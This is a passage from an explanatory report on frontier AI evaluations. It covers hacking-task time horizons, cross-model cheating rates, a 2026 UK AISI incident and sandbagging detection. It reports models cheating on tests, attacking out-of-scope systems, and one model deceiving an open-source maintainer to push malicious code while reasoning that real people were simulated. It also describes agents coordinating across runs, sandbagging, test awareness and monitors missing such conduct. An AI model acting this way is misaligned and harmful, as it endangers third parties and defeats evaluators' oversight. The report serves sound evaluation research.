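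So both explanations were partly right. Two developers beat the trend in the same month, but Anthropic probably beat it by more.

Epoch also explains why many people had thought the models were equal. Some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, whereas the companies in Project Glasswing received the stronger version. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The difference became clearer on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench, in which models try to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

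The size of Mythos Preview's lead is less certain than its existence. Epoch took some scores from independent testers and others from developers, who often use different harnesses. Anthropic made one of the benchmarks that contributed most to the lead. For some tests, Epoch estimated the highest score a perfect model could get. It used 65% for ExploitGym because its creators thought that many of the software flaws in it could not lead to a full exploit, but any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

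Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the evidence for a leap in finding them is weaker. Epoch found no flaw-finding benchmark still hard enough for the best models, so it looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

That is a huge increase, but Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. A fair test would give an older model the same budget and code.

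Reports from users are mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result is weaker evidence than the curl case.

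Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Both would save human reviewers a lot of time, even if the model found no more flaws than its predecessors.

### Fitting the line

To interpret a lead of seven months over the trend, readers need to know how the trend was calculated. AISI measures its own trend with time horizons, a method that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The evaluator first finds out how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed people on just over a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

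The evaluator then fits a curve to each model's results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, the model's chance of success is 80% on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. AISI prefers the stricter 80% horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that horizon was 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks.

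The last step is to take the most capable model at each date and fit an exponential curve to their horizons:

*H*(*m*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*D*)

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *m* is the number of months since then, and *D* is the doubling time in months. A new model's lead over the trend is *D* × log₂(measured horizon / predicted horizon) months. If the trend predicts a horizon of one hour and the model reaches four, the model is two doublings ahead. That lead is 9.4 months if *D* is 4.7 and 16 months if *D* is 8.

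In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, which means they grow almost threefold in a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI made the February estimate before it reported on either model. This matters because an extreme result pulls a fitted line towards itself and so looks less extreme. To check whether the estimate depended on any one earlier model, AISI left out each in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included.

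But two models released in the same month can't show whether progress has become permanently faster. A one-time jump followed by the old rate of growth would look the same at first, and AISI left the question open. Epoch AI had a related problem when it looked for acceleration in other AI measures, because one of them had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models on the results. Many hacking tasks can be checked this way too, so fast progress on them may not carry over to other work.

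### When the tasks become too easy

A time horizon can be measured only if the model fails some tasks. The longest narrow task in AISI's suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth when AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

A perfect record on six tasks is weak evidence of a model's overall success rate. A model that could solve only 61% of all tasks of that length would still have about a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random. A model with a perfect record could therefore have an 80% horizon below 8 hours, or one of several days. AISI keeps the token limit partly for this reason, even though it understates what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

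METR's suite was running out of hard tasks too. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also became more sensitive to how METR analyzed the data. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the estimated 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. By May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

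The obvious solution is to add harder tasks, which METR did in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

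The update also included tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single trend line for "AI capability" would not show this difference.

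When evaluators introduce new tasks, their old and new results are no longer directly comparable. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the models it left out were far from the frontier and would hardly have changed the trend, but others were no longer available or couldn't run without major changes to the harness. An evaluator who wants a long baseline has to keep access to old models.

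*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope or a model's lead over it, so a comparison between models is safer than a statement that a model can do "a week of work".

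*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found an error that would affect the comparison. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, it fitted a more flexible curve to the relationship between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model could appear to leap ahead of an exponential trend just because its time horizon was crossing that easier range. This can't explain why Mythos Preview solved AISI's longest tasks, but it's a good reason to be careful with claims that progress sped up when horizons were still measured in minutes.

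### Judging open-weight models by the same baseline

AISI also used its results to estimate how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor misuse or withdraw it after release. Defenders can use the estimated lag to judge how long they have to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards.

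To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, AISI finds an earlier closed model with similar results and counts the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, a lag of 4 months. On the ranges it was closer to Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

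The estimate is rough. To keep its results comparable with older ones, AISI used only 70 of its tasks, 8 of them at expert level. It made no special effort to elicit the open models' full ability, so the estimate probably understates that ability slightly. The results on the ranges may also reflect general difficulty with long tasks rather than a lack of hacking skill. But CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, reached a similar result by a different method. It judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities, not just its hacking, to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

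How large a difference in ability a lag in months represents also depends on the rate of progress. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the frontier models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If progress gets faster, the same lag will mean a larger difference. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models of February, before the jump in April, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

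The next test was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and planned to make open-weight later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. That result alone might suggest that K3 had matched Mythos Preview, which three months earlier had been the only model to finish the range.

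The other models' results show that K3 hadn't caught up with the most capable US models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Four closed models had already finished the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. K3's average is close to Opus 4.6's 16 steps, which would put K3 about five months behind on this range, in line with AISI's earlier estimate. K3 finished the range once in 10 attempts, but this is weak evidence of its ability because the result is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from below 1% to 45%.

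ExploitBench showed a clearer difference. K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved the most serious outcome the benchmark measures, which is running code of its own choice on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

The two institutes also placed K3 on a scale of overall cyber ability, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, a lead that size would raise a 50% chance of success to 91%. K3's position is less certain than the other models' because the way it was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, so they had to estimate its position from ExploitBench alone. They had tested the US models with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

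## Cheating and unauthorised actions counted across models

Cheating can inflate results such as UK AISI's hacking scores, and the rule-breaking may be more worrying than the score. Evaluators have therefore begun to count such behaviour and compare the counts across companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI made an early attempt to compare models in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Both published their results that August.

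OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were the best at sticking to a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On questions that tempt models to make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong.

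Anthropic ran simulated scenarios about misuse, flattery of users, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. The good result for o3 is more convincing because a competitor ran the tests, not OpenAI.

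OpenAI warned that these were not "apples-to-apples" comparisons. In its test of conflicting instructions, testers had found the hostile conversations by working with particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. This method is unfair to the model the testers started with. Suppose 1,000 possible attacks each have a 10% chance of working on model A and, independently, a 10% chance of working on model B. The testers try them all on A and keep the 100 or so that work. If A responds the same way again, it will fail all 100 while B fails about 10, so A will look ten times worse even though the two models are equally robust.

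The bias can instead favour A if A's developer trains it to resist the attacks before the comparison. OpenAI said it expected Claude to do well because the attacks targeted OpenAI's models. Claude's narrow lead over o3 on this test is therefore weak evidence that Claude is better at following instructions.

### Five models and one monitor

An outside evaluator can avoid some of this unfairness by using tasks that it didn't design around one company's model. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reports how three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models behaved on AISI's hacking tasks. In each task, the model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system, under rules about what it may attack. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat.

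All five models sometimes tried to cheat. They commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software for the answer. AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked.

Because there were so many runs, AISI used a language model as a monitor to read the record of each run and flag cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases that people had already identified to estimate how much it missed. The monitor may still miss some cheating, so the rates are lower bounds.

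AISI reportedly ran each model 475 times. The table gives the reported rates for four of the models, with standard errors that assume independent runs.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating (%) | Implied number of runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 | 67 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 | 43 | 1.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 | 37 | 1.2 |

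GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview differ by 6.3 points, with a standard error of 2.0 points, so the gap is about 3.1 standard errors. Because five models make ten possible pairs, picking out an extreme pair requires a stricter threshold than 1.96. A common correction raises it to about 2.8, which the gap still exceeds. The two Claude models differ by only six runs, or 0.7 standard errors, which is too little to tell them apart. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also too close to tell apart.

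The figure of 3.1 standard errors is only a rough guide, because some tasks lead to more cheating than others and so the runs are probably not independent. Suppose the 475 runs were five attempts at each of 95 tasks, and cheating correlated at 0.5 between attempts at the same task. The variance of each rate would then be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would shrink to 1.8 standard errors. But if both models tend to cheat on the same tasks, comparing them task by task would make the difference more certain.

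AISI found no clear trend between cheating and capability. Auditing a single model could not have shown this, because it yields only one cheating rate and one level of capability. Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% of runs, the lowest of the four rates in the table, despite its exceptional hacking ability. An auditor who tested only that model might have blamed its cheating on that ability. AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on how a model is trained, and not just on its raw ability.

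Five models are too few to rule out a trend, though. In a standard test of rank correlation, five models give a significant result only if their order by cheating is exactly the same as their order by capability, or exactly the reverse. AISI could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

AISI also lacked the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out when it studied what models wrote about their cheating. This may have affected their measured cheating rates too, because the monitor uses reasoning as well as actions. Without the full reasoning, it could miss the intention behind a harmless-looking action or the innocent explanation for a suspicious one. The gap in cheating rates between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is therefore somewhat less certain.

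Even access to the models' full reasoning would not have been enough to detect cheating. Models often wrote nothing about it, and some considered whether an action was cheating and then did it anyway. Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions in question. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

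### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Cheating made METR's capability estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol almost useless. When METR tested the model on its software tasks in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, the model obtained hidden information about the expected answers.

METR usually counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

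The estimate moves so much because it depends heavily on a few long tasks. On the curve that METR fits to its results, with *k* set to 1, a horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to a 41% success rate on 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours corresponds to 94%. If a model cheats on most of the longest tasks, which horizon it gets depends on whether the evaluator counts those runs as successes. Allowing the cheating had a smaller effect for GPT-5.4, where the estimate only about doubled, from 6 hours to 13.

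None of the three rules measures what the model can do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure is too strict if the model could have solved the task properly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs can bias the result because it removes the tasks on which the model chose to cheat, which may be the ones it found hardest. In this case, it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

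METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend across models. This shows how comparing models can help when a test breaks down, although some of the evidence came from the developer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. That suggests the strict rule understated Sol's ability, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

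GPT-5.6 Sol stood out for cheating in METR's tests but not in AISI's, where its cheating rate was slightly below GPT-5.4's. The two groups used different tasks and slightly different definitions of cheating. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate therefore describes a model on a particular test, and evaluators shouldn't compare rates from different groups.

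METR found the open cheating partly reassuring because, if OpenAI and METR could detect it, they would probably have detected more dangerous behaviour too. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might only have learned to hide their misbehaviour. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, but METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

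### The July 2026 incident

A week after publishing its study of cheating, UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* explains that the test compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, so it could measure the models' full ability.

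AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used deception to try to get a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
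| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI lists the actions by model and says that GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in one run. The other nine affected runs must therefore be Mythos 5's, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that number.

Fisher's exact test on 9 of 43 runs against 1 of 35 gives a p-value of 0.02, which would be significant if the runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and files for them to reuse, and later agents found and used them.

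If six of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of such leftovers, excluding them would leave 3 of 37 runs against 1 of 35, and the p-value would rise to about 0.6. The number six is invented, but the example shows how much the result depends on an assumption that AISI knows to be false. Comparing 17 actions with 2 would be even worse, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent.

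Faulty tasks can also distort the counts. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. If Mythos 5 got more of these prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol, or more runs on a harder range, its count would be higher for reasons unrelated to the model. The mistake can't explain every case, since some agents went out of scope even with the correct instructions.

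One such attack is enough, without a significance test, to prove that a model can behave this way. Testing whether Mythos 5 is more prone to such attacks than other models required a new experiment with independent runs.

### Replaying the attack in simulation

AISI ran that experiment in the autumn, using simulated environments so that no model could reach the real internet. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, first replayed the incident. They took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would harm a real person.

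After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the replay, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

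Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability can't explain the errors. All the errors also favoured carrying on with the task. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning". An auditor with only Mythos 5 could have found the same errors but would have found it harder to rule out poor reasoning ability.

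The replay has the same weakness as the 2025 exchange, because AISI built it around one developer's model. The other models took over a task in which Mythos 5 had already chosen its target and prepared the attack, so their results don't show how often they would have begun such an attack themselves.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers created 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the challenge and, when a model held back, examined why.

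| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery (%) | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
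| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra is too large to be due to chance. Even if each model had only 100 independent results, one per scenario, the gap would be about four standard errors. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are effectively tied, though Opus 4.8's true rate may be higher than measured because it often ran out of context before finishing.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or against the rules. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if it were more capable or the attack were easier. The results for OpenAI's later models are consistent with this, as the rate rose to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

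This rise contrasts with AISI's July finding that cheating did not increase with capability. Capability may matter a lot for misconduct that requires skill but little for simple cheating. Any of these models can easily search the web for an answer, while an attack of this kind takes many difficult steps. Capability clearly isn't the only factor, though, because Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5.

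UK AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reported that Astra carried out these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a rate close enough to the later 32% that chance could explain the difference. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI's covers its alignment tests as a whole and AISI's covers one kind of attack with the cyber filters off. AISI's result shows that an overall improvement can hide a serious decline in one area, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI inflated its safety claim.

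### Models that suspect a test

Some models noticed that the scenarios were artificial, which could bias the rates in either direction. A model may attack targets it thinks are fake when it wouldn't attack real ones, or behave better than usual because it thinks someone is testing its alignment.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in under 10%. Astra's 32% may therefore overstate how often it would behave this way on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that its attacks still broke the rules of the task. Models can also be wrong about what is simulated, as Mythos 5 was when it told itself that a real person was simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

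The opposite bias could affect Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the newer models suspected this much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. AISI says it can't confidently credit the training.

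Test awareness could explain the whole difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 only if it were almost universal. If Mythos 5.1 attacked in 60% of runs where it didn't suspect a test and in none where it did, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs for its overall attack rate to be 0.3%. This is possible, since a model may suspect a test without writing that it does, but it seems more likely that at least part of the improvement is real. METR's worry from June applies here too, because both explanations would produce the same table of attack rates.

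### Where experience helped and where it misled

UK AISI's extensive experience with agents on the internet led it to the wrong decision in July. For earlier models, it had judged that the benefits of open internet access outweighed the risks, because agents needed to download tools and real attackers have internet access too. AISI admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It had also assumed that models with alignment training didn't need explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone.

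UK AISI had a warning before the July incident. In the cheating study, it described a model with open internet access that was given a faulty task it couldn't solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI strengthened its own defences but had not yet protected other people's systems from the agents when the July incident began, four days after it published this account.

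Results for earlier models would have been little help in predicting which model would misbehave. Mythos Preview had the lowest of the four reported cheating rates, yet Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Mythos 5.1 then almost never attacked in the simulations. Because models from the same developer can differ this much, an evaluator can't assume a new model will behave like the last one. The evaluator can use a baseline to see that a new result is unusual, but only after testing the model safely.

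The lack of live monitoring made the incident worse. AISI stopped the test within an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier and was caught only by general security monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he too thought it needed purpose-built monitoring.

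AISI is now adding monitors that can block an action during a test, and it requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. Its work on the cheating monitor should help, but a monitor tuned on known cases can miss new ones. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

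Experience was more useful for finding old incidents. AISI began auditing its past evaluations, and Anthropic did the same after models gained access to outside systems during its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 records found three incidents. The search missed a set of runs with internet access, and Anthropic noticed the omission only while gathering records to share with METR. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

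Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test the method well. A search that detects half of all such incidents would have a 6% chance of finding all four, and one that detects 80% would have a 41% chance.

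## Models trained to underperform: the sandbagging auditing game

Sandbagging lowers a model's score through deliberate mistakes, which can look just like honest ones. Cheating to raise a score often leaves a trace, such as a forbidden web search.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarizes research from 2024 showing that language models can sandbag. Van der Weij and colleagues instructed frontier models to do badly on selected tests, and the models complied. Meinke and colleagues found that some models underperformed strategically without being told to.

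In December 2025, researchers from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which describes a contest between a team that trained models to sandbag and a team that tried to identify them. The detecting team got most of the models wrong. But the rules kept that team from comparing the suspect models with one another, so the contest did not show how much a cross-model baseline would help.

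### Predicting what a model should score

An evaluator with such a baseline can predict a model's score on a sensitive test, such as one on hacking or virology, and then compare the actual score with the prediction. This is possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 even between benchmarks in different categories.

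Ruan and colleagues developed this kind of prediction in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). To forecast complex abilities without paying to train new models, they used the published results of existing ones. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they reduced the benchmark scores of 77 models to three numbers per model and used an S-shaped curve to turn those numbers into a predicted score. Epoch AI now uses a simpler method for its capability index, fitting a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at each level of general ability.

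In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the differences between models on the benchmarks they shared. One number tracks general ability, and the other separates models by the kind of task they are better at. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. For newly released models, predicting the other scores from five known ones gave a median error of 4.8 points. The aim was to save money on testing, but an evaluator can use the same predictions to look for suspiciously low scores.

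In an invented example, a model's other results predict a score of 70 on a virology test, and the residuals of honest models have a standard deviation of 4 points. The model scores 58. In standard deviations, its residual is

z = (58 − 70) / 4 = −3

If residuals follow a normal distribution, an honest model would score this low about once in 740 times.

If the model imitates a weaker one on every test, the evaluator estimates its general ability from those poor results, so the predicted score falls too, perhaps to 59. A score of 58 is then only a quarter of a standard deviation below the prediction, and the evaluator doesn't detect the sandbagging.

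A spread of 4 points is also optimistic. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 4.6 points is a median error, so half of the errors are larger. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be 6.8 points, and the 12-point shortfall would be only 1.8 standard deviations. Very large errors are more common in their data than that distribution predicts. Part of the spread comes from mixing scores from different harnesses, so an evaluator who runs every model on the same harness should be able to predict scores more precisely.

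### False alarms

Even with a 4-point spread, most of the models that the test flags could be honest, because sandbagging is presumably rare. Suppose 2% of models sandbag on the virology test, and the evaluator flags any score at least two standard deviations, or 8 points, below the prediction. This flags 2.3% of honest models. It also flags 60% of the sandbagging ones, if each hides about 9 points. Out of 1,000 models, the evaluator would flag 12 of the 20 that sandbag and about 23 of the 980 that don't. The chance that a flagged model is sandbagging is

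(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.023) ≈ 0.35

A threshold of three standard deviations would raise this to about 77%, but the evaluator would catch only 23% of the sandbagging models. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. At the two-deviation threshold, an honest model that takes ten sensitive tests has a 21% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the residuals are independent.

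A flag is a reason to investigate, and the evaluator should start with the innocent causes. The developer may have filtered virology papers out of the training data, so the model never learned the subject. The model may also be refusing questions that sound dangerous, or the harness may not suit it. The evaluator can count refusals and try a second harness, but usually has to ask the developer about the training data.

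Some models also simply have uneven abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller pattern in benchmark results, beyond general ability, of strength on agentic tasks combined with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. If evaluators predicted such a model's mathematics score from its general ability alone, the actual score would look suspiciously low.

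It can be hard to tell whether knowledge has been filtered out of a model or is only hidden. If a developer tries to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model, the knowledge may remain even though it no longer appears in the model's answers. Taylor and colleagues list this shallow unlearning as one way a developer could cause sandbagging by mistake.

### Clues in individual answers

An evaluator who has a model's answer to each question can look for odd patterns within a test. A model that fails easy questions and gets hard ones right is suspicious even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried this on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They used other models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was, then prompted models to be as cautious as possible during the test. These models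 were faking good behaviour rather than hiding an ability, but the statistics are the same in both cases.

The method flagged at least 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour on some of the questions, but only 35% of runs in which it changed its behaviour on all of them. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of these uniform cases. This comparison requires an honest earlier result, so it can't help with a new model that has sandbagged from the start.

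Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their threshold to flag 10% of normal models. If 2% of models sandbagged and the method caught 90% of them, a flagged model would have only about a 16% chance of being a sandbagger. They also warn that models that scheme may be harder to catch than models that follow a prompt. Odd patterns can also have innocent causes. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) used a similar statistic on medical exam questions and traced the anomalies in one group of models mainly to trouble with the question format.

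Another approach is to give a model a reason to sandbag and see whether its score falls. *Propensities Please* (2026) tells the model that a harmless test measures dangerous capabilities, and that those capabilities will be removed if it scores high. It then repeats questions the model had answered correctly without the warning. The comparison also requires a second run without the warning, because some of the first correct answers will have been lucky. If a model always solves half of the questions and solves each of the rest 60% of the time, it will get only about 85% right on the repeat even if it isn't sandbagging.

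A model that tries too hard to fail may score below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and 16 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A score that low suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this principle to catch people who fake mental impairment, but it did not work on the small language models in *Below-Chance Blindness*. According to a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B mostly chose answers by their position in the list when told to underperform. A model that aims for a mediocre score would also escape detection, since its score would not fall below chance.

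### The two teams and their models

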